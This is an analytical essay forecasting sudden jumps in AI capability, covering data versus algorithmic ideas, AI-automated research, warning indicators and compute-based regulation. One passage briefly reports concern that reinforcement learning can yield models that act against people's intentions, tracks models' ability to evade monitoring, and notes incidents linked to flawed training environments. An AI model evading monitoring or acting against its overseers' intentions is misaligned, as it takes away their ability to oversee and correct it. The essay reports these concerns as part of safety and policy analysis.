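Another kind of idea, one whose benefit grows with the size of the training run, could cause a jump because the compute needed to exploit it already exists. The transformer was one such idea, and Forethought thinks such ideas have mattered even more than Gundlach and colleagues found. Gundlach and colleagues counted mixture-of-experts designs as a fixed gain of about twofold, but Forethought cites two later studies in which the gain keeps growing with compute. One estimates a 7-fold gain at 10²² FLOP, and the other estimates a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP.

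An idea like this brings a larger gain the later it is discovered. In Forethought's example, an algorithm that would save a factor of 3 if found today might save a factor of 100 if found after years of further growth in compute. Under the earlier formula for the transformer, in which the gain rises with compute to the power 0.35, such an idea would bring a gain 25 times as large at 10²⁶ FLOP as at 10²². A developer who found it now would get the whole gain in its next large run.

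But as an idea's value grows with compute, the idea also becomes harder to miss. Forethought imagines a world in which nobody had found the transformer by 2026. A good transformer might then beat older networks by a factor of 1,000, and a badly built one by a factor of 100, so even a clumsy first attempt would stand out. With less compute, a researcher has to notice a small advantage over an old method that others have spent years tuning. Large undiscovered ideas should therefore be rare at scales that many developers have already explored. They are more likely at the largest scale anyone can afford, where few people have run experiments. A developer that multiplies its compute several times in one step would have the best chance of finding one.

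Reinforcement learning on checkable problems may be an example of a new idea causing a large jump. Forethought calls it probably the greatest single leap in AI performance of recent years, and thinks its value likely grows with scale because it works badly on small models. Forethought admits that nobody has measured this effect of scale as carefully as they have for pretraining.

### Whether AI systems can supply the ideas

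The argument so far assumes that people have to find the missing method. But AI systems now do a growing share of research, and Pachocki thinks they could soon find many new methods. In mathematics, AI has recently solved famous problems one after another. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports that "we could conceivably see a similar avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. OpenAI takes this possibility seriously but isn't forecasting it.

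Some of OpenAI's figures provide similar evidence. Huxiu's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026), a Chinese account of Pachocki's essay, reports that the share of two-to-four-hour tasks OpenAI's agents finish on their own rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. It adds that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has contributed to insights about pretraining.

METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026), by Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush, looked for signs of such an effect in public data by comparing the rate of discovery in many fields before and after January 2026.

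| Series | Earlier rate | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Security flaws disclosed in cURL, a data-transfer tool | 9 in 2025 | 36 by 24 June |
| Security flaws disclosed in OpenSSL, an encryption library | 6 in 2025 | 39 by 5 August |
| New combinatorics papers posted in a month | 368 on average in 2025 | 743 in July |
| Strength of the chess program Stockfish on fixed hardware | about 50 Elo points a year since 2013 | no acceleration |
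| Fastest training of a small image classifier to 94% accuracy | steady improvement | a new record by an AI system, no clear acceleration |

They concluded that the discovery of security flaws had sped up sharply and mathematics somewhat. They found no clear change in seven series that track the efficiency of algorithms. The first two results need some discounting because many of the new flaws in cURL were minor and a count of papers is a poor measure of discovery. Mathematics has also advanced since August. By late November, according to Huxiu, Anthropic's mathematicians and Claude had published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in about 17 million lines of computer-checkable code.

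The flat result for algorithms matters most here, because better training methods are algorithms. METR calls it a puzzle. Experiments that need a lot of compute can't be the whole explanation, since the record-setting run for the image classifier takes about two seconds. The results in these contests may already be close to the best anyone can do, as Byrnes's first school of thought would predict. If so, we can learn little from them about whether AI could find a new kind of method.

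An important new idea could also be kept secret. AI companies have good reason to keep better training methods to themselves, and METR notes that Anthropic limited Claude Fable 5's usefulness for requests aimed at developing frontier language models. A separate METR report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), records that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic presumably knows something that would help its rivals, but outsiders cannot tell whether it is a new idea, a data method or a piece of engineering, or whether an AI found it.

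### What AI contributed to the NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model quickly on fixed data, is a more detailed test because every improvement is public. By March, 77 records had cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a factor of 31. A researcher working with Claude Code classified these records for METR's *Evidence on AI R&D Progress from NanoGPT* (2026).

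Techniques that entrants took directly from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times faster. Techniques they adapted contributed a further factor of 3.0, and ideas invented in the contest a factor of 1.6. On a logarithmic scale, inventions supplied only about 14% of the progress. Records that METR classed as shallow or moderate, such as changing a setting or moving to a newer library, accounted for a factor of about 21. So a researcher, human or AI, can make much of this progress without a deep idea.

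The contest did produce one deep idea, a new optimiser called Muon, which was introduced in the third record. The Chinese developers of Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 later used Muon in much larger models, so a small experiment can sometimes reveal an idea that works at the frontier.

Four of the 77 records credited an AI system alongside a person, and none of the four relied on a deep idea. One system, Station, found that the program had been ignoring one of its settings, a bug that people had missed for months. METR warns against concluding that AI has shallower ideas than people, because the four resemble other recent records. It is also unclear how much guidance the systems had or how many attempts failed.

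Agents have become better at this kind of work. In *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (May 2026), the AI company Prime Intellect let two agents work for two weeks on a version of the contest that counts training steps. In about 10,000 runs, they lowered the record from 2,990 steps to 2,930, a gain of 2%. The runs used 14,000 hours on H200 chips, which would cost about $35,000 at an assumed $2.50 an hour. For the timed contest, The Decoder reports METR's rough estimate that people need 16 hours of work, worth about $2,500, for each 1% gain in speed. The two measures differ and the human figure leaves out computing, but as of May the agents did not appear to be cheaper than people.

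In a later comparison, Prime Intellect started agents at 3,290 steps, when the human record was 2,600. Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726 after almost nine days, closing 81.7% of the gap, and Opus 5 closed 53.6%. Fable 5 did much better than the May agents but still did not match the human record. Catching up with known results is also easier than going beyond them, since a model may have read about the methods.

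### Why automated research still needs compute

AI agents can propose thousands of ideas, but testing them takes compute. Assuming the GPUs ran at 40% of an H200's theoretical speed, Prime Intellect's 10,000 runs used about 2 × 10²² FLOP in total. A single test at 1% of the compute of a 10²⁶ FLOP training run would use 50 times as much. If the most valuable ideas help only at large scale, small runs will fail to reveal many of them, and even a company with a million AI researchers would have to ration its large experiments.

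Forethought uses a reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues to estimate roughly how much algorithmic progress has depended on growing compute. With compute growing as it actually did, algorithmic efficiency doubled about every 7 months from 2017 to 2025. With compute held at 10¹⁸ FLOP, efficiency would have doubled only every 13 months, and nearly all of that progress would have come from the switch to transformers. But the past may be a poor guide. Forethought points out that much larger computers could bring a stock of unexplored ideas within reach, and that AI researchers with a fixed but very large supply of compute might then find them quickly.

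Automation would speed up work on data too, as Ryan Greenblatt has pointed out, since agents can already run routine tests of different filters. Small tests can mislead here, too. Forethought cites the paper *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, in which filtering helps small runs but becomes less useful as compute grows, until it is best not to filter at all. Automated research therefore doesn't especially favor the idea view, because it could make both data and algorithms improve faster, with large experiments as the scarce input for each.

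It could favour one kind of idea, though. If Byrnes is right that the missing method needs little compute, agents could test many candidates for it on ordinary hardware, and a lack of large experiments would not hold them back. But they would first have to think of a deeper idea than most of those they have contributed to the speedrun. The recent proofs in mathematics make that easier to believe than it was in the spring, but mathematical problems come with an exact statement of what would count as a solution, and nobody has written one for learning as efficiently as a child.

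## How much warning each view would give

Outsiders might notice nothing of a learning method as efficient as a child's until it worked, whereas they can often watch a company collect a new source of data. The data view therefore seems to promise more warning. Warning time is the interval between the first sign that outsiders could have recognised and the jump itself:

warning time = date of the jump − date of the first recognisable sign

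The result is negative if outsiders recognise a jump only after it has happened.

Both dates can be disputed. ImageNet was public three years before AlexNet, but few people in 2009 had reason to expect more from it than from other data sets. Companies also use new models themselves before they release them. Faisal (2026) notes in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that the lowest point on Anthropic's curve belongs to a system the company had deployed only internally. Anyone who dates a jump from the product's release puts it too late and overstates how much warning there was.

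### Public, private and secret inputs

How much outsiders can see depends on which input arrives last and on who holds it.

| Last input to arrive | Past example | What outsiders could see beforehand | Likely warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public data | ImageNet | the data set, among many that led nowhere | up to about three years |
| Private data | InstructGPT's demonstrations | hiring, purchases, suppliers' revenue | months, or none if the data set is small |
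| Published idea | the transformer | the paper and small experiments | two or three years |
| Secret idea | OpenAI's recipe for o1 | rumours, then the finished model | little or none |

In principle, public data gives the longest warning. Anyone could download ImageNet in 2009 or the checkable mathematics problems in 2021, about three years before the jumps that used them. But researchers ignore most new data sets, so a forecaster who predicted a jump after each release would nearly always have been wrong.

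A company can keep the contents of a private data set secret, but it often has to hire experts or buy from suppliers to build one, which outsiders can notice. Barber and Denain learned the prices of RL environments from 18 interviews, and reporters can find out which kinds of work buyers want covered. These signs are easy to miss when the data set is small, as with InstructGPT, for which OpenAI needed only about 40 contractors.

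Published ideas pose much the same problem as public data. The transformer paper came out three years before GPT-3, and STaR two years before o1. Readers could have tested both methods, but not every other idea published in those years, and small tests would have understated the transformer's value.

If a developer keeps a new idea secret, the first sign outsiders see may be an unexplained rise in test scores. Inspectors can help a little. For example, METR could not publish much of its evidence about Anthropic, but it had kept the right to disclose that the company had removed some of it, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

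Secrecy also makes the remaining signs easier to misread. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that outsiders had generally overestimated the company's compute use. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and McCandlish attributes many of the recent gains to better algorithms. Analysts who overestimated the compute would have credited chips with improvements that came from better algorithms.

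How much warning a jump gives depends more on whether the last input it needs is public than on whether that input is data or an idea. In 2012, the ImageNet images, the contest results and the winning method were all public. Developers now keep most of their training data and many of their methods private, so the next jump will probably come with less warning than past ones did.

### Why a long wait makes a larger jump

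While one input is missing, progress on the others can accumulate unused. In the model where the scarcest input sets the limit, suppose available compute grows 4.1-fold a year but developers lack a method for using it. If the method arrives after one year, it releases a 4.1-fold gain. The gain is 17-fold if it arrives after two years and 69-fold after three.

OpenAI's pretraining may have worked this way. If the company failed to scale up for two years, it would have built up a 17-fold backlog from compute alone. Unused improvements to algorithms and data, at the older estimate of 2.83-fold a year, would multiply that by 8, to about 135-fold. The fall in loss from GPT-4o's level to 0.76 was equivalent to between 19 and 1,000 times more compute, depending on the assumed floor. A two-year backlog could therefore explain the fall, but the range is so wide that this is weak evidence.

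Larsen and colleagues worry that a limit on pretraining loss would create an "overhang" of unused algorithmic improvements. If companies stopped training models below a certain loss but kept improving their algorithms, a company that later broke the limit could use all the accumulated improvements at once and return to something close to the original trend. A rival that had stolen the improvements could do the same. Larsen and colleagues still support a limit, because the delay buys time and companies might lift it gradually, but they would prefer one that also restricted work on algorithms.

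Outsiders can often see part of the backlog even when they can't see the missing input. Data centres are hard to hide, and gw regards OpenAI's two years of trouble with pretraining as common knowledge. Well before February 2026, then, outsiders had a sign that a large jump would follow if the company solved its problems, but they couldn't tell whether that would take three months or three years. Christiano's argument that weak versions of an idea come first is somewhat reassuring, because developers who adopt a method while it is still poor use up the backlog in stages.

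### A forecast from Morris's four breakthroughs

Jack Morris's list gives a crude estimate of how often jumps arrive. It contains AlexNet in 2012, the transformer in 2017, InstructGPT in 2022 and o1 in 2024. Suppose that such events arrive at random with a constant average rate, which statisticians call a Poisson process. Four events in the 14 years from 2012 to 2026 give

rate = 4 / 14 = 0.286 a year

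If the rate is λ, the chance of no event in t years is e^(−λt). The chance of at least one in the next two years is therefore

1 − e^(−0.286 × 2) = 1 − e^(−0.571) = 0.44

Four events could easily have come from a much lower or higher true rate. If we start with the Jeffreys prior, a standard vague assumption about the rate, and update it on the four events, the expected number of events in 14 years follows a gamma distribution with shape 4.5. The middle 90% of that distribution runs from 1.66 to 8.46.

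| | Low end | Simple estimate | High end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected events in 14 years | 1.66 | 4 | 8.46 |
| Rate a year | 0.119 | 0.286 | 0.604 |
| Chance of another within two years | 21% | 44% | 70% |

Averaging over the whole distribution gives 45%, so the uncertainty hardly changes the central figure. But because of that uncertainty, the record is compatible with a jump by the end of 2028 being anywhere from fairly unlikely to more likely than not.

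The list isn't a fair sample, although this range assumes it is. The window starts in 2012 because AlexNet came out that year, which guarantees at least one event and raises the estimate. Counting only the events after AlexNet lowers the chance to 35%. Morris also chose the events with hindsight, and other choices are just as defensible.

| Events counted since 2012 | Number | Chance within two years |
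|---|---|---|
| The transformer and o1 | 2 | 25% |
| The transformer, InstructGPT and o1 | 3 | 35% |
| Morris's four | 4 | 44% |
| Morris's four and AlphaGo Zero | 5 | 51% |
| Those five and OpenAI's 2026 break in loss | 6 | 58% |

InstructGPT is the obvious advance to drop from Morris's list, since it barely changed benchmark scores, while AlphaGo Zero is missing only because Morris was writing about language models. Wissner-Gross's older list has six advances in the 21 years from 1994 to 2015, the same rate as four in 14 years. The match is weaker confirmation than it looks because both men picked a handful of memorable successes, and Wissner-Gross's period begins and ends with one.

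The rate of jumps may also have changed. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had become roughly twice as fast, mostly because AI was doing research. If jumps also came twice as often, the simple estimate would rise from 44% to 68%. With METR's range for the speedup, 1.3 to 3 times, it would be between 52% and 82%. But the speedup concerns ordinary progress, and a company can make small improvements twice as fast without finding large ones any sooner. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, infers from the speedup that a shortage of compute for experiments has not yet stopped extra research labour from helping. He thinks the shortage could still do so later, especially if the best ideas show their value only at larger scales.

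Nor does this forecast cover the much larger leap that Byrnes expects, because none of the counted events was of that kind.

### Whether the old data lags still apply

In Wissner-Gross's six cases, the data set was complete an average of 2.7 years before the advance. If that gap still held, the data set behind a jump in 2027 or 2028 would have been complete between about spring 2024 and spring 2026, and a forecaster could look for it now.

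Future lags will probably be shorter. ImageNet led to a jump only after someone trained a large network efficiently on GPUs. A company that orders RL environments today already has a model, the chips and a training program, so it can use each batch on delivery. These environments also have no completion date from which to measure a lag, because developers keep replacing tasks that their models have mastered. Lags had already shortened by the time of InstructGPT, when OpenAI had a version trained on its first demonstrations within about a year of GPT-3.

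Checkable mathematics problems are a counterexample, because three years passed between the public collections and o1. A long lag is therefore still possible when the missing input is a working method. But even the old average offered less warning than it seemed to, because the lag was a year or less in two of the six cases, and in every case a forecaster would have had to pick the right data set. A sensible planner would treat three years as the most warning a new data set is likely to give, and a few months as normal for data that a company buys for its own use.

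### Jumps that outsiders recognise afterwards

Cotra and Denain date the break in OpenAI's pretraining loss to February 2026. They published their analysis on 24 November, so anyone who relied on it got no warning and learned of the break about nine months after it happened. Secrecy caused nearly all of this delay, because OpenAI had released the figures only two days before the analysis came out.

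Even live figures would have taken time to become convincing. GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, had a loss 0.028 below GPT-4o's, more than a year's fall at the old rate of 0.022 a year. But GPT-5.2 later had about the same loss as GPT-4, so an outsider following each release would have seen a break that soon disappeared. After February 2026, loss fell 0.134 a year faster than before, so it took about two and a half months to fall an extra 0.028. An outsider who remembered GPT-4.5 might reasonably have waited until May to be convinced. The size of the break was still unclear in November, when METR, according to Techkoll, put the new pace at four to ten times the old one, depending on how one fits the trend.

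Greg Brockman's remark about two years of research was a hint at the time. He made it around March, almost exactly when the line bends. But companies often describe their next product in such terms, and outsiders had no number to check the remark against.

The speedup of 2024 took even longer to confirm. According to *METR Time Horizons*, METR mentioned in its original study that the time horizon might have started doubling every 3 to 5 months in 2024, instead of every 7, but it had only six data points for this. METR later added models from 2025 and found a doubling time of about 3.5 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year.

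When a jump is a change in slope, it inevitably takes some time to recognize. Suppose models typically fall within 3 points of the trend on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the pace doubles from 6 points a year to 12. It will take a year for a new model on the faster trend to be 6 points above the old trend, which is twice the usual scatter. Comparing several models with the old trend can reveal the change sooner. Recognizing the change late is still useful if the faster pace lasts, because most of its consequences are yet to come.

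### Which indicators would help

Dataset releases are the weakest available indicator of a coming jump. They produce many false alarms, and the companies most likely to cause a jump seldom publish their data. A release deserves attention mainly when it provides a kind of training signal that models have not had before, as ImageNet did through its size.

Spending on RL environments gives better warning because companies put money where they expect results. The total matters less than what the environments cover. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) relays Anthropic's statement that it has thousands of RL environments, but these could all be programming exercises or could include a first serious attempt to train models in accounting. Barber and Denain found that demand was moving towards office work, so if the data view is right, models should improve unusually fast at office tasks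 over the next year or two. This would be a fair test, since there is no comparable reason to expect a new algorithm to favour office work.

A forecaster can also look for kinds of work that have only recently become possible to check. Reinforcement learning needs a reliable automatic grader and a model that already succeeds a few per cent of the time, and outsiders can test for both. They could run a released model 100 times on tasks in the new area. If its true success rate is 2%, they would have an 87% chance of seeing at least one success. In mathematics, problems with known answers existed from 2021, and GPT-4, released in March 2023, could solve many of the easier ones. This test would therefore have given about 18 months' warning before o1. It would not have shown when the jump would come, and a forecaster who expected it in summer 2023 would have been more than a year early.

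Small demonstrations are the natural warning sign of a jump from a published idea. One impressive result is weak evidence, because methods that work in a small network often fail in a large one. A series of experiments in which a method's advantage grows with size is much stronger evidence. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew in this way. Small demonstrations won't reveal ideas that look useless until someone pays for a very large run.

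When a method is secret, outsiders depend on what the company discloses. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee the AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. A sudden shift of compute towards one stage of training would suggest that the company had found something there, even if it did not say what. Anthropic has published its own figures and plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations check them. A company can still choose when to publish, as OpenAI did with its loss.

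### Kaplan's objection to pretraining loss

Loss could give earlier notice than most product tests, because a company can measure it before reinforcement learning begins. But loss doesn't show what a model will be able to do. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss.

Kaplan objects to basing a limit on loss, mainly because loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning. Faisal gives the figures, using capability scores from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index.

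| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Similarly, though on a smaller scale, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that loss gives a lower bound on capability but no upper bound. A sharp fall in loss therefore gives forecasters a reason to expect stronger models, but a flat curve doesn't rule them out, since the curve stayed flat throughout the arrival of reasoning models.

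Kaplan has two further objections. First, a company could change its training in a way that worsens the reported loss without making the model worse. In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a very capable model that never writes the letter Z would have infinite loss on ordinary text. Second, a limit on pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. 凤凰网科技 reports that Anthropic has evidence that flawed training environments contributed to some recent incidents.

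These two objections apply less to loss as a warning sign. A company has a strong motive to distort its loss figures if they limit what it may train, and a weaker motive if outsiders only watch them. In both uses, loss still misses the effects of reinforcement learning, so Kaplan would also track models' capability after training, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research. Capability tests come too late to warn the company that has just trained the model, but auditors inside the company could still use them to warn everyone else before release.

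### A single gain or a lasting faster pace

The gains from a fixed stock of data should eventually run out. With ImageNet this took years, because better networks kept reducing the error on the same images until 2017, when little error remained. Sources that developers can keep extending, such as self-play or RL environments, could in principle support faster progress for longer.

The record since 2024 looks like a lasting change so far, since by nostalgebraist's account OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up once and then kept the faster pace. But a temporary spurt can look the same for several years. Suppose reinforcement learning starts with 1% as much compute as pretraining and catches up over two years, while total compute grows 4.1-fold a year. Compute for reinforcement learning then grows 41-fold a year, or 5.4 doublings. If each doubling adds 1.5 points to a trend that was already gaining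 6 points a year, progress goes through three phases:

| Phase | Points a year |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning grows | 6 |
| While it catches up with pretraining | 14 |
| After it has caught up | 9 |

All the numbers are invented except the middle rate, which matches the 14 points a year that Epoch AI measured for reasoning models. In this example, part of the speedup lasts, and the rest ends when compute for reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as the company's total compute. A forecaster who extended the middle phase three years too long would overestimate capability by 15 points.

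AI-led research could also keep the pace high, which makes the two explanations hard to separate. Davidson points out that some of the recent speedup came from progress becoming easier, as with reinforcement learning, rather than from more research effort. If the easy gains run out while AI keeps adding research labour, the measured slope might not change. The best evidence would be a company's record of how much it spent on reinforcement learning for each model, but no company has published one.

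### How quickly rivals catch up

A jump at one company gives some warning of the same jump at others. DeepSeek matched o1's score on a mathematics competition within about four months of o1's first release. Anthropic's pace doubled more than a year after OpenAI's, though nobody has shown that the cause was the same.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates how fast the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls in general. For each level, it fits a line over time through the models that reached it with less compute than any before them. For models from 2023 to 2025, the compute needed fell between 16-fold and 60-fold a year, depending on how one averages the levels. The older figure of about threefold covered only pretraining, while this one includes later training. The paper forecasts a 20-fold fall for the following year, with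 an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

If efficiency improves 20-fold a year, a rival with a tenth of the leader's compute would catch up with a given model in about nine months. Across the estimate's interval, the delay ranges from five months to more than three years. The estimate could also be too high, because it relies on outsiders' guesses about compute. If they overestimated the compute used for the closed models that first reached each level, as McCandlish says they did with Claude, the efficiency gains of later models would look larger than they were.

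Rivals should catch up fastest when the last input was public, since they have it too. They can often copy part of a private data set by training on the leader's outputs. A secret method should take them longest to reproduce, though DeepSeek needed only months.

### What rules based on training compute would miss

Several laws use training compute to decide which models need scrutiny. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and a US order that President Trump revoked in January 2025 set its threshold at 10²⁶. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) explains why this once made sense. Large training runs need scarce chips and a lot of energy, so regulators could see who was preparing one, and scaling laws roughly predicted what it would produce. A compute threshold therefore gives warning when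 compute is the last input a new capability needs.

A jump that comes from new data or a new method can occur below the EU's compute threshold. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token, so training it on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The reinforcement learning that turned it into R1-Zero would add roughly 4% if the chips ran at 40% of their theoretical speed. R1-Zero matched o1 on competition mathematics with total training compute of about a third of the threshold. The EU can also designate a model based on its capabilities, but Caputo expects regulators with limited staff to rely in practice on the compute figure when deciding which models to examine.

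The largest developers' models may now fall below the higher threshold too. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, notes that McCandlish's figure of less than 10²⁶ FLOP includes reinforcement learning. backslashN fears this undermines international agreements that would verify compliance by monitoring large computing clusters. A reply on the same page points out that McCandlish spoke of most models, so the most capable ones could still be above the threshold. McCandlish says the threshold can miss capable models. IT之家 reports that Anthropic had supported 10²⁶ as a starting point in California and has proposed 10²⁵ since June 2026.

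Lowering the threshold tenfold would not help for long. If the compute needed for a given capability falls 20-fold a year, then in about nine months developers will be able to match a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today using less than 10²⁵. Regulators could keep lowering the threshold, but each cut would bring in more small developers whose models pose little risk. Caputo suggests that they also monitor data, new algorithms and the compute that models use when answering. New algorithms are the hardest of these to monitor from outside, and companies have the most reason to keep important ones secret.
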